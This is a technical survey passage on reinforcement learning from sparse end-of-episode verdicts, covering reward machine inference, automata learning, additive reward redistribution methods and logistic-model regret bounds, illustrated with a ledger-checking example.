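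*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that alternates between learning a reward machine and learning a policy. The program trains the agent on a guessed reward machine and stores every episode whose rewards differ from the machine's predictions. It then looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in all the stored episodes. It can do this by writing a logical formula that has a solution only if some machine with k states fits the data, then increasing k until a solver finds a solution. Without the preference for small machines, the program could memorize the stored episodes and learn nothing about new ones.

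In one of their experiments, a simulated car must drive from A to B. On ordinary roads it must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection, and on priority roads it must not stop at intersections at all. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching B lawfully and 0 otherwise. The labels indicate whether the car has just stopped at an intersection, whether it is on a priority road and whether it has reached B. Each episode lasted 100 steps, and the program could revise its machine after every 100 episodes. Xu and colleagues ran everything ten times.

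Joint inference reached optimal policies within 100,000 steps, or about 1,000 episodes. Two other methods still earned almost no reward after up to two million steps. One of them was Q-learning with a memory of which labels had occurred so far. This memory wasn't enough because it recorded only that the car had stopped at some intersection, not whether it had stopped at the current one.

The experiment shows that a learner can find useful memory from a sparse reward, but the conditions were favourable because the car moved deterministically and the labels and rewards contained no errors. To save time, Xu and colleagues also replaced the search for the smallest machine with a faster merging method, for which their convergence proof doesn't hold. The proof also requires very long episodes, with 8,191 steps needed for ten environment states and a three-state machine.

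### When the only label comes at the end

Both of these methods are designed for a reward at every step. Gaon and Brafman also use the beginnings of each stored history as examples, which produced so many negative examples that they kept only 1,000. Xu and colleagues store a reward for every step. If the ledger overseer judged the session after each step as though it had ended there, "skip, check, delete" would produce "fail, pass, fail", and the learner could identify which steps mattered. With a single verdict at the end, the learner receives only "fail". It can fill in zeros for the earlier steps, but these add no information because they are known in advance.

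The learner is left with a set of accepted strings and a set of rejected ones. Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether an automaton with at most k states fits such data is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Xu and colleagues point out that the same is true when every step has a reward, so step rewards give the learner more evidence but don't remove the worst case. Gaon and Brafman cite a result by Kearns and Valiant that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every automaton from labelled examples, even approximately.

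If the machine is small, a computer can still try every possibility. There are only 157,464 machines that end in a pass or a fail with three states and three possible events, but more than 10¹⁰⁰ with ten states and ten events.

For small machines, a lack of varied episodes is likely to be the bigger problem. If the agent has never made a check after a deletion, the two-state machine in which a later check makes up for a deletion fits every verdict so far. Training on that machine would teach the agent that it can delete things as long as it checks something afterwards. Gaon and Brafman stress that the agent has to explore whole sequences, and that trying every action in every state is not enough. They also found that an agent tends to repeat the first rewarded sequence it discovers, which gives the automaton learner little new data.

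State merging and solver-based search can run on end verdicts alone, because they need only accepted and rejected strings. L* is an even better match, since a membership query is a request for a verdict on a complete session. If the overseer is willing to judge written descriptions of sessions, the agent doesn't have to perform them.

Some overseers find it easier to compare two sessions than to judge one. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L* to such comparisons with an algorithm called Remap. Remap queries a teacher, who says which of two sequences is better or that they are equally good. The table of verdicts therefore holds unknowns instead of values. Remap merges the unknowns that must be equal and uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy the preferences. If the only values are pass and fail, one strict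 preference determines the verdicts of both sessions, because the preferred one must have passed and the other must have failed.

Remap finds the smallest correct automaton with a polynomial number of queries if the teacher can answer equivalence queries exactly. This is hard for a person, who would have to look at a wrong machine and produce a session on which it errs. Hsiung and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that tests the machine on random samples. If a machine agrees with the overseer on 300 random sessions, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to sessions drawn in the same way, so a machine that is wrong about deletions could easily pass if deletions are rare.

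Inconsistent verdicts are a separate problem, because a program that must fit every verdict may add states to explain a mistaken one. Gaon and Brafman assume deterministic rewards and note that a random reward is hard to distinguish from one that depends on the history.

Other researchers put randomness into the machine itself. Dohmen and colleagues (2022) make the transitions random in their probabilistic reward machines. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, give the example of a warehouse robot that finds its item not ready 20% of the time, in which case the machine stays in the same state. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022) make the rewards random instead. Random rewards better model an overseer who mistakenly fails one good session in twenty, because the session was good and only the report was wrong.

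### What a known machine saves

If the machine is known, the agent only has to learn how the environment behaves. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that runs continuously for T steps. Its regret is how much less it earns than the best policy would earn at its long-run average rate. Let O be the number of observations (the screens in the ledger), A the number of actions and Q the number of machine states. The diameter D is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get between the two observation-state pairs that are furthest apart.

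For a deterministic machine, the regret of one of their algorithms is at most of the order of

D √(O A T (O + log T)).

A similar algorithm that treats the product as an ordinary decision process, without using its structure, has the bound

D √(O Q A T (O Q + log T)).

The first bound is smaller by a factor of between √Q and Q, depending on T. For the three-state machine, the factor is between 1.7 and 3. The bound is smaller because the agent only has to learn which screens follow which, and it can calculate the machine's moves. Bourel and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can have regret below the order of √(D O A T). This lower bound doesn't contain Q, but a larger machine can still increase D.

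Treating the whole history as the state would be far worse than using the product. In a continuous run, no history occurs twice, so the agent can never return to an earlier state. The diameter is then infinite, and the second bound gives no guarantee.

When episodes have H steps, there are finitely many histories, and the comparison is less simple. The main term in Lin and Zhang's regret bound is √(H O A T), which again does not depend on Q. They say that a standard algorithm on the product can do no better than √(H Q O A T). If that algorithm used histories as states, the 300 pairs in the ledger example would become about 2 × 10⁵³ histories. In their own bound, the machine's size adds only a logarithmic factor, even when the machine is enormous. An agent that knows the rule can learn how the screens follow one another and calculate the verdict for any history.

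Lin and Zhang extend this to any non-Markovian reward. Their agent first explores for on the order of O⁵A³H²G²/ε² episodes without seeing any rewards, where G is the highest possible return (1 for a verdict). It can then find a policy within ε of the best, but only with a planner that can solve the resulting problem. For an arbitrary table of verdicts, planning may mean searching all the histories. So a compact machine mainly reduces computation when the rule is known. When the rule is unknown, it also reduces the number of verdicts needed, because one verdict can be evidence about many histories.

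These guarantees describe very long runs. Lin and Zhang's main term dominates once T exceeds H³O³A², which is 200 billion steps for the 20-step ledger sessions. They also assume that the agent knows the machine, on the grounds that people usually write the reward function themselves. This is reasonable for a programmed reward but not for an overseer who judges by eye. Bourel and colleagues let the agent observe the machine's current state and leave the hidden-state case to future work.

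### Deadlines and endless runs

The bound for arbitrary rewards contains the episode length H for a good reason. Linear temporal logic is usually applied to infinite runs, where "eventually" has no deadline and "always" means forever. For such goals, the size of the environment and the required accuracy are generally not enough to set in advance a number of practice steps that guarantees a nearly optimal policy.

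To see why, suppose an agent has to choose one of two rooms and can't leave it afterwards. Each room has a button. In one room, every press opens a safe with probability p, and in the other the button does nothing. The goal is to open the safe eventually. The agent is certain to succeed in the right room, however small p is, and certain to fail in the wrong one. Suppose that before choosing, it practises in both rooms for a total of n presses. If p is 1/(100n), there is at least a 99% chance that the safe never opens during practice. In that case, the agent has no evidence about which room is right and can do little better than choosing at random. More practice doesn't solve the problem, because p could be even smaller.

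With a deadline of 20 presses, the right room succeeds with probability at most 20p. If p is too small to detect during practice, the choice of room hardly matters. For example, with n = 1,000 practice presses and p = 1/(100n), the right room succeeds at most 0.02% of the time. The same reasoning applies to "never delete anything" if one room causes a deletion with probability p at each step. Some goals for infinite runs, such as "the second step is a check", are still learnable because a fixed number of steps decides them.

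This obstacle doesn't arise when an overseer judges finished episodes, because the goal then has a deadline. It returns if an agent trained on 20-step sessions then runs indefinitely under the same rule. A policy that deletes something in one session out of 1,000 passes up to 99.9% of sessions, but it has a 63% chance of deleting something at least once over 1,000 sessions.

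## The case for fitting additive step rewards

A learner that doesn't know the overseer's rule can fit step rewards to the original state without searching for the right memory, though the rewards then add up to the verdict only approximately. Supporters of this approach accept some error because a reward at every step makes learning much more efficient. They need the fitted sum to guide the agent towards better behaviour, even if overseers don't judge by adding.

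### What a reward at every step saves

If an episode has 1,000 steps, each of which adds or subtracts one point at random, the total has a standard deviation of about 32 points. To estimate the effect of one action on its own step to within a standard error of half a point, a learner needs about 8,000 episodes with the action and 8,000 without it if it is given only totals, but about eight of each if it is given the points for that step.

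Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, explain that late rewards cause high variance in methods that learn from whole-episode totals, and high bias in temporal-difference learning, because the agent learns from estimates that are still wrong. They tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning method, on two simulated walking tasks, withholding the rewards and delivering them together after a fixed number of steps. SAC performed worse as the delay grew.

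Evolution strategies avoid the problem by trying many variants of a policy and comparing only their totals. However, they don't use information about which step led to which, so they usually need more data. SAC needs less data because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by older versions of the policy. It keeps past steps in a replay buffer and reuses them many times. Each stored step needs its own reward, which an additive fit supplies.

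### The least-squares fit

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, assume that the episode score R(τ) is approximately a sum of step rewards. For a pass-or-fail judgment, R(τ) is the verdict y. A neural network with parameters θ computes a reward r_θ(s,a) for each state and action, and training minimizes

L(θ) = E[(R(τ) − Σₜ r_θ(sₜ,aₜ))²],

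where the average is over the stored episodes. Their examples of scores with this structure include the distance a robot runs and the time a journey takes.

The strict overseer in the ledger passes only "check, check". One point per check is enough to teach the agent to check both times, and a least-squares fit also rewards checks. If the four possible episodes are equally common in the data, the best fit gives 1/2 for each check and 0 for each skip, plus a constant of −1/4. It predicts 3/4 for "check, check", 1/4 for each mixed episode and −1/4 for "skip, skip". Every prediction is off by 1/4, but "check, check" still has the highest total.

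### Randomized return decomposition

The least-squares loss is expensive for long episodes because the network has to process every step to make use of a single score. Ren and colleagues' method, randomized return decomposition, estimates the sum from a sample of steps:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy and stores it with its score.
2. The program draws a few stored episodes and picks K steps at random from each.
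3. It adds up the network's rewards for those K steps and multiplies by H/K to estimate the total for all H steps.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the episode's score.
5. It trains the policy on the learned rewards, and the cycle starts again.

In the main experiments, the episode length H was at most 1,000 steps, and the network processed K = 64 steps from each sampled episode. For four episodes, it therefore processed 256 steps instead of up to 4,000.

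The estimate is right on average, but sampling adds noise, which the squared loss penalizes. Suppose a ten-step episode has a score of 10 and we sample five steps, doubling their sum to estimate the total. If the network gives each step 1 point, every sample gives an estimate of 10, and the error is zero. If it gives one step 10 points and the others nothing, the estimate is 20 when the sample includes that step and 0 when it doesn't. The squared error is 100 either way, even though the rewards for all ten steps add up to the correct score.

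Ren and colleagues prove that the expected loss is L(θ) plus the average over episodes of

H² V(τ) · (1/K) · (1 − (K−1)/(H−1)),

where V(τ) is the variance of the learned rewards within the episode. The extra term disappears when K = H. In a 1,000-step episode, its weight at K = 64 is about 1.5% of its weight at K = 1.

This penalty acts as regularisation. With only one score per thousand steps, many different reward functions can reproduce all the scores, including some that would be useless for training a policy, and the penalty favours the simpler, smoother ones. Ren and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts the penalty, and it did worse in most of their locomotion tasks. Smooth rewards are a sensible guess for a runner, since every stride contributes to the distance, but a worse one for a ledger session in which a single deletion decides the verdict.

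### Giving every step the episode's score

Gangwani and colleagues use an even simpler method, uniform redistribution, which needs no reward network. The reward for a state and action is the average score of the past episodes that contain them:

r(s,a) = E[R(τ) | (s,a) occurs in τ].

The per-step reward r(s,a) comes from a smoothed version of the usual objective, which replaces a trajectory's own score with the scores of other trajectories that share a state and action with it. Rearranging the averages turns this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with r(s,a) as the reward.

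In small problems, the program keeps a list of scores for each state and action. In large ones, where almost no state occurs twice, it labels every stored step with its episode's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. It then relies on the network that estimates Q-values to average over similar steps. Ren and colleagues prove that their method gives the same rewards, divided by H, when K = 1, all episodes have the same length and the network can represent any function.

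Uniform redistribution can reward a useless action that often occurs alongside a useful one. Suppose the score is 1 if the agent checks the first payment and 0 otherwise, whether or not it checks the second. The agent checks the first payment half the time, and in 90% of episodes it checks both payments or neither. The average score is then 0.9 for episodes with a check on the second payment and 0.1 for episodes without one, so the second check looks valuable. A least-squares fit can separate the two actions because the agent checks only one payment in the other 10% of episodes, and it gives the second check no credit.

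### The locomotion experiments

Both teams tested their methods on bodies that learn to move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent received a single score at the end of each episode and nothing before then.

In 2020, Gangwani and colleagues compared uniform redistribution with three alternatives, using five runs for each task. Uniform redistribution needed the least data in every task. Two of the alternatives also learned, but much more slowly. One rewards the agent for resembling its own best episodes, and the other uses a transformer trained to predict the final score. The third, SAC trained directly on the final score, learned no useful behaviour.

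A year later, Ren and colleagues used the same kind of test with 30 runs per task. Their method, randomized return decomposition, generally learned faster and ended with better policies than uniform redistribution, RUDDER and two other methods. They kept the settings that Gangwani's team had tuned for uniform redistribution, which they had found more stable than the standard ones in most tasks. They also tried sample sizes (K) from 1 to 128. Larger samples generally helped, but going beyond 64 made a clear difference only in HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early. In four Atari games, with five runs each, their method did best in three and uniform redistribution did best in the fourth.

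These were good results for learning from one number per episode, but they don't test holistic verdicts, where the score depends on how the steps combine. In both teams' locomotion experiments, as in Ren and colleagues' Atari games, the final score was the sum of the simulator's ordinary step rewards, so the methods only had to find a useful approximation to that sum. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found that the learned reward for a step correlated strongly with how far the body moved forward in that step.

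### What later methods keep

Xiao and Jiao (2025) argue in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* that earlier methods wrongly treat steps as independent. Their network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each step's reward. To compute the training target for one step, the method draws random rewards for all the other steps and subtracts them from the episode's score. If every standard deviation is fixed at 1 and the draws contain no noise, the method reduces to the least-squares fit.

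Xiao and Jiao's method keeps the additive assumption, because its mean rewards depend only on the current state and action and still have to add up to the score. Their evidence for dependence between rewards is that consecutive rewards are correlated, with a correlation of 0.92 in the Hopper task and 0.01 in Reacher. Rewards can be strongly correlated even when the score is exactly their sum, since a body that is running fast now will probably be running fast a moment later. The method beat randomized return decomposition, the only baseline, on most of six locomotion tasks, where the score was also a sum of step rewards.

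Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, replace numerical scores with comparisons between episodes. They rate trajectories with the Elo system from chess, in which a player's rating rises after a win, and rises more if the opponent had a higher rating. They too make the additive assumption, that a trajectory's rating is the sum of ratings for its steps. They report better results than their baselines in four Atari games with up to 5,000 steps.

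The preferences in those games came from written rules rather than people. In Pong, the episode with the better points margin ranks higher. If the margins are equal and the agent didn't win, the longer episode ranks higher. Except for ties between winning episodes, a sum of per-step rewards can reproduce this ranking if each step earns a tiny bonus on top of the points, so the preferences in the Pong test are almost additive.

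Several methods also distribute a score over steps, but without assuming that the overseer reached it by adding up step scores. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) rewards each turn of a conversation for the change in a measure of progress and gives the final turn the rest of the outcome score. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward to earlier events that help explain the outcome, using weights that depend on the whole trajectory. *RREDCoT* (2026) divides the score among segments of a language model's reasoning, with weights that sum to 1. All three preserve each episode's total exactly, as RUDDER does, so unlike an additive fit, they can accommodate a holistic verdict. *RREDCoT* also warns that some popular training methods reweight steps without preserving the total, which changes the optimal policy.

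*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) gives credit only to selected decisions instead of fitting a sum over all the steps. In a simulated watch-repair task, the method needed an average of 1,532 episodes over 20 runs to learn the right decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. One decision at the start determined the score 50 steps later, so the task doesn't test how the method handles decisions that interact.

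Other researchers explicitly drop the assumption that step rewards add up to the delayed reward. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) model non-additive delayed rewards in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*. In *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, Tang et al. (2025) use a network that processes each step in the context of those before and after it. They find that redistribution gets harder as the scored sequence gets longer. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) also uses a network that processes many steps together. By default the network ignores their order, but the paper recommends adding position information when the reward is non-Markovian.

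### When supporters expect the approximation to be safe

The additive approximation is most plausible when steps interact weakly. Xiao and Jiao, for example, expect simpler methods to do about as well as theirs when steps depend little on one another. Supporters also rely on the training data coming from policies close to the current one, and on the program refitting the rewards as the policy changes.

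The strict overseer's rule shows why these two features help. Suppose the agent checks the first payment with probability p and, independently, the second with probability q. The pass rate is pq. The best additive fit to the agent's own episodes values checking the first payment at q more than skipping it, and checking the second at p more. The pass rate also rises at rate q as p increases and at rate p as q increases, so the fit gives the right direction for a small change in policy even though the verdict is not a sum. The same is true of any verdict if the agent chooses its actions independently and later states don't reveal earlier actions.

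The fit also becomes more accurate as the agent's behaviour becomes more consistent. Its mean squared error is p(1−p)q(1−q), which is 0.0625 when both probabilities are 1/2 and 0.0081 when both are 0.9. But the rewards must be refitted as the policy changes. The reward for checking the first payment is 0.5 when the agent checks the second payment half the time and 0.9 when it does so 90% of the time.

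Gangwani and colleagues argue that the rewards don't have to be accurate everywhere. If the goal is always to the right of the starting point, rough rewards on the left do no harm as long as they discourage the agent from going there. In their 50-by-50 grid example, the rewards became sensible along the diagonal path to the goal but stayed imprecise in two far corners. They compute the rewards from the agent's past episodes, so the rewards become more accurate where the agent goes. They argue by analogy with an older search method that this should steadily improve the policy, but leave a proof of convergence to future work.

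Keeping the data close to the current policy limits the reuse of old data, which was one of the main reasons for wanting step rewards. Ren and colleagues' replay buffer held a million steps, or 1,000 full-length episodes, from many versions of the policy. Suppose half the stored ledger episodes came from an agent that checked the second payment 50% of the time and half from one that checked it 90% of the time, and both checked the first payment equally often. The fit would then value a first check at 0.7 instead of the current 0.9. Using only recent episodes would correct the value, but the agent would need new verdicts more often.

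## Learning from one pass-or-fail verdict per episode under a logistic model

A learner can predict the verdict from a description of the whole episode, without estimating step rewards. Chatterji and colleagues do this with logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. They prove that the agent's average pass rate approaches that of the best policy. Efroni and colleagues had proved similar results for an overseer who reports a noisy sum of step rewards, but left open the case where the feedback is a curved function of a score. Chatterji and colleagues solve this case for the logistic curve, and their score doesn't have to be a sum over steps.

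### The protocol and the model

The agent plays N episodes of H steps in an environment with finitely many states and actions, and its only feedback is a pass-or-fail verdict at the end of each episode. The verdict is partly random, so the same trajectory may pass in one episode and fail in another.

A known rule turns each trajectory τ into a list of d numbers, its features φ(τ). For a ledger session, the features might be the number of checks and whether the agent deleted anything. Each feature has a weight that the agent doesn't know. The weighted sum of the features is the latent score

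z = w⋆ · φ(τ),

and the trajectory passes with probability

μ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A latent score of 0 gives an even chance of passing, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. Every trajectory's feature vector has length at most 1, and the weight vector has length at most B, which is given to the agent. The score therefore lies between −B and B.

The features can be sums over steps. In one of the paper's examples, there is a feature for every combination of step, state and action, equal to 1 if that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. But features can also describe how steps combine, which lets the model cover verdicts that no summed score can produce. Take the economical overseer, who wants exactly one of two payments checked. Let c₁ and c₂ be 1 for a check and 0 for a skip. The score

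−2 + 4c₁ + 4c₂ − 8c₁c₂

is 2 after exactly one check and −2 otherwise, so the right episodes pass 88% of the time and the wrong ones 12%. The product c₁c₂ makes this possible, because it depends on both steps at once.

The agent tries to pass as many episodes as it can, so a policy's value is its pass rate, the average of μ(z) over the trajectories it produces. Regret compares the agent with the best policy of any kind, including policies that use the episode's whole history.

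### Why the best policy may need memory

The best action can depend on the score so far even when the latent score is a plain sum over steps, as with the pass mark of 10 points. Suppose the agent has one choice left and its current state is the same whatever happened earlier. Playing safe leaves the score unchanged, while gambling adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability.

| Score so far | Chance of a pass if it plays safe | Chance of a pass if it gambles |
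|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.881 | 0.741 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.259 |

With a score of +2, the gamble leads to 4 or 0, so the average pass probability is (μ(4) + μ(0))/2 = (0.982 + 0.5)/2 = 0.741. An agent should therefore play safe when it is ahead and gamble when it is behind. If the two scores are equally likely, an agent that remembers its score passes 57% of the time, while one that doesn't passes half the time whichever action it chooses.

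The gamble doesn't change the average score, so it makes no difference to an agent that maximizes average score. It does change the pass rate, because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. Above zero, a gain of 2 raises the chance of a pass by less than a loss of 2 lowers it, and below zero the reverse is true.

This difference disappears in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, where each sequence of actions produces exactly one trajectory. Since μ is increasing, the trajectory with the highest score is also the most likely to pass. If the score is a sum over steps, the agent can find that trajectory by ordinary planning and needs to know only the current state and the step number.

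### Learning by optimism

The main algorithm in the paper adapts UCBVI, a standard method for ordinary rewards that gives the benefit of the doubt to whatever the agent has rarely tried. After a first episode of random actions, it repeats five steps:

1. It estimates the weights from all past verdicts by regularised logistic regression.
2. It adds a margin to each trajectory's estimated chance of passing, larger for trajectories with unfamiliar features, and caps the result at 1.
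3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting what followed each action in each state, and adds a bonus for every rarely tried action.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest average total of these inflated estimates, among all policies that may use the history.
5. It runs that policy for one episode and records the trajectory and the verdict.

The regression chooses the weights w that minimize

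−Σ [y log μ(w·φ(τ)) + (1−y) log(1 − μ(w·φ(τ)))] + ½‖w‖²,

where the sum is over past episodes. The first part is small when the predicted chances match the verdicts. The second part is the regularisation, which keeps the weights small while there are few verdicts. Without it, a single pass would push the weights towards infinity, because a larger score always makes that pass more probable.

The margin in the second step is

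√κ · β · √(φ(τ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(τ)), with Σ = κI + Σ_past φφᵀ.

Here κ is the curvature constant, β is a confidence factor that grows slowly with the number of episodes, and the matrix Σ records which directions in feature space the past trajectories cover. In the simplest case, all n past trajectories have the same feature vector as τ, and that vector has length 1. The margin is then β√(κ/(κ+n)), so it takes 3κ episodes to halve it.

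Optimism limits the regret because an agent that plays a policy with an inflated estimate loses at most about the amount of the inflation, and nothing if the policy is as good as estimated. When the policy is worse than estimated, the episode gives the agent evidence about something uncertain. The margins and bonuses shrink as this evidence accumulates.

The margin can shrink extremely slowly. With five features, B = 2, a million episodes and 95% confidence, the formula gives a β of about 2.4 million by the end. The margin for a trajectory with features of length 1 is then still in the thousands, far above the cap, so the agent would treat the trajectory as certain to pass. The proof shows how regret grows in the long run, but this version of the algorithm is unlikely to work well in an experiment of ordinary size.

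### What the regret bound contains

With high probability, the regret after N episodes is at most of the order of

[H√((H+S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))] √N + (H+S)HSA,

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and the expression omits logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode shrinks like 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. The last term doesn't multiply √N, so it matters less and less.

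The two terms with H in the square bracket come from having to learn how the environment behaves. For ordinary rewards, the best possible regret is of order √(HSAN). Chatterji and colleagues' bound has extra factors of H and S because their estimates must hold for verdicts that depend on the whole trajectory. The proof has to cover every possible partial history at once, and the number of these grows exponentially with H. But only the logarithm of that number enters the bonus, so the bound grows polynomially with H.

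The remaining term in the bracket accounts for learning how the overseer judges. For ledger sessions with 20 steps, 100 screens and five actions, the environment's part is about 5,300, ignoring constants and logarithms. With B = 2, the overseer's part is about 900 for five features and 9,800 for ten. It grows as d to the power 3.5, so it soon makes up most of the bound as features are added.

### The curvature constant

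κ is the largest value of 1/μ′(z), where μ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, over all trajectories and all weights of length at most B. Since μ′(z) = μ(z)(1 − μ(z)), the slope is 1/4 at an even chance and close to zero when a verdict is nearly certain. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits (2020)* describes κ as a measure of how far the model is from a linear one.

If some trajectory has features of length 1, κ is exactly e^B + 2 + e^(−B). The paper gives the bound as exp(B), which is correct to within a factor of 4.

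| B | Range of pass probabilities | κ | √κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.018 to 0.982 | 57 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 0.0025 to 0.9975 | 405 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.00005 to 0.99995 | 22,000 | 148 |

A verdict gives little information about the score where the logistic curve is flat. Raising the score from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a pass from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. An agent would need many more verdicts to detect the second change. *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that explores first and then recommends a single action. Because of this uneven slope, the actions with the highest immediate reward may not be the most useful for finding the best recommendation.

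The bound also gets worse as the overseer becomes more consistent. If some trajectory passes 99% of the time, κ is at least 101, and if one passes 99.9% of the time, κ is at least 1,001. A completely consistent overseer doesn't fit the model with any finite B. The worsening bound seems to reflect the method of proof more than a real difficulty, since a consistent overseer is easier to learn from in simple cases. For the two-payment ledger, one verdict from a completely consistent overseer on each of the four possible episodes would reveal the whole rule.

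Flat regions may also do less harm than √κ suggests, because an error in the score there hardly changes the predicted chance of a pass. Work on logistic bandits supports this. In this simpler problem, the learner repeatedly picks one action and sees a yes-or-no result, without moving through states. Earlier regret bounds for it grew in proportion to κ. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) removed κ from the main term and left it only in a term that matters less in long runs. Chatterji and colleagues build instead on a later result by Russac and colleagues because it applies directly to the ordinary regression estimate, without the earlier approach's extra projection, which might be too hard to compute. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* proves that an exponential factor is unavoidable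 when the agent instead maximizes the hidden sum.

### A version that plans in polynomial time

Choosing the optimistic policy may be intractable. Ordinary planning works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for each state. This works because the rewards of separate steps add up. Here neither the chance of a pass nor the margin is a sum over steps, so a direct search would have to consider every history.

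Chatterji and colleagues therefore give another version of the algorithm that needs three further assumptions:

- The features are sums over steps, so φ(τ) = Σₕ φₕ(sₕ,aₕ).
- The features of different steps are orthogonal, which means that each step uses its own directions in feature space.
- The environment is explorable. For every direction in feature space, some policy produces features that average at least ω in that direction, where ω is a positive number.

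If the latent score is a sum, the agent can plan with a running total instead of the whole history. The safe-or-gamble choice, for example, depends only on the score so far. The planner keeps three totals, for the score, the margins and the transition bonuses. It rounds them to a fine grid and works backwards over every combination of state and rounded totals.

The margin also has to become a sum of separate margins, one for each step. This sum is never smaller than the original margin, so the estimates remain optimistic, but it could be much larger if the agent had little data in some feature direction. To prevent this, the algorithm first learns a mixture of exploratory policies by repeatedly training a policy to produce features in the least-covered direction. It then plays that mixture with probability 1/t^(1/3) in episode t, which amounts to about 15,000 exploratory episodes in a million.

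The exploration makes the regret grow faster. Its main term is of the order of

(√(κH) d/ω) (d³ + B^(3/2)) N^(2/3).

Halving the average shortfall now takes about eight times as many episodes, instead of four times as many. In exchange, the planner runs in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, H, d, B, the length of the estimated weights and the required accuracy. Polynomial time can still be far too slow. In the ledger sessions, the transition bonuses alone can add up to 38. If all three totals stay within 40 and the plan may lose at most 0.1, the grid has about 7 × 10²⁰ entries for each step. Most of the grid's size comes from tracking the uncertainty, because a planner that knew the weights and transition probabilities would have to track only the score.

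Explorability is also harder to satisfy than it looks. The paper's example, which has one feature for each combination of step, state and action, never satisfies it. In every episode, exactly one of the step 1 features equals 1, and the same is true for step 2. The difference between the two steps' totals is therefore always 0, so no policy makes progress in that direction. In the two-payment ledger, the condition holds with ω of about 0.71 if each payment has its own feature, equal to +1/√2 for a check and −1/√2 for a skip. But a score built from these features can't express the strict overseer's pass mark without an added constant feature, and the condition as written excludes a constant because no policy can change its sign.

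The experiment in the appendix uses neither algorithm. In each episode, the agent gets a new random starting point and goal and moves around a 10-by-15 grid for 30 steps. It passes if it is at the goal or a neighbouring point for all of the last three steps. Chatterji and colleagues trained a small neural network with REINFORCE, a method that makes the actions in passing episodes more likely, using 30 sampled episodes for each update. Over 40 runs, they found that it could learn a good policy. The experiment tests neither the logistic model nor the use of memory, because the verdict came from a fixed rule and the network saw only the agent's position and the goal. It shows that a much simpler method can learn from one verdict per episode when the agent can pass by walking to the goal and staying there.

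### Scores with more than two levels

An overseer may be willing to give a grade instead of a plain pass or fail. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the model to scores from 0 to K−1. Each level i has its own weight vector wᵢ, and the chance of that score is

P(y = i) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(τ)).

With two levels, the softmax model is the same as the logistic model with weights w₁ − w₀. The agent tries to maximize the average score, which treats the levels as evenly spaced. An overseer who considers the step from 0 to 1 more important than the step from 2 to 3 would have to assign the levels different numbers.

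Elahi and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, so it has to learn only how the overseer scores. With each weight vector no longer than B/K, the main term of their regret bound is

(32K e^(8B)/λ) (log K + 2B) √(½N log(12N/δ)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and λ measures how well the trajectories so far cover the feature space. This again grows as √N, apart from logarithms, but the dependence on B is much steeper. For two levels and B = 2, e^(8B) is about 8.9 million, while √κ is about 3.

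The bound also assumes λ is above zero, which is never true for the model as written, because adding the same vector to every wᵢ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the weights completely. Setting one weight vector to zero removes this ambiguity. Even then, λ is zero in the earliest episodes if there are several features, because a single trajectory can't cover them all. The paper suggests regularisation for such cases, but the stated bound doesn't include it.

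Their form of optimism does little to encourage exploration because it adds the same margin to every trajectory's estimated score. This doesn't change which trajectory looks best unless an estimate reaches the maximum score. Chatterji and colleagues use a larger margin for unfamiliar trajectories, which makes the agent more likely to try them.

In the experiments, an agent on an 8-by-8 grid has 50 steps to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a danger square. It moves in the intended direction 91% of the time. The score is 0 if the agent ends on the danger square. Otherwise, the score rises with each coin and is highest when the agent collects all three and ends at the goal. Elahi and colleagues fitted softmax weights to this scoring rule and then generated the feedback from those weights. The seven features record the agent's final distances to the goal and the danger square,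 whether it ended at either, and which coins it collected.

They did 20 runs of 6,000 episodes, with four and with six score levels, and concluded that the agent learns an optimal policy. The agent learned more slowly as they replaced more of the scores with random ones. This tests the effect of careless scoring but not of wrong features, because the features were correct by construction in every run.

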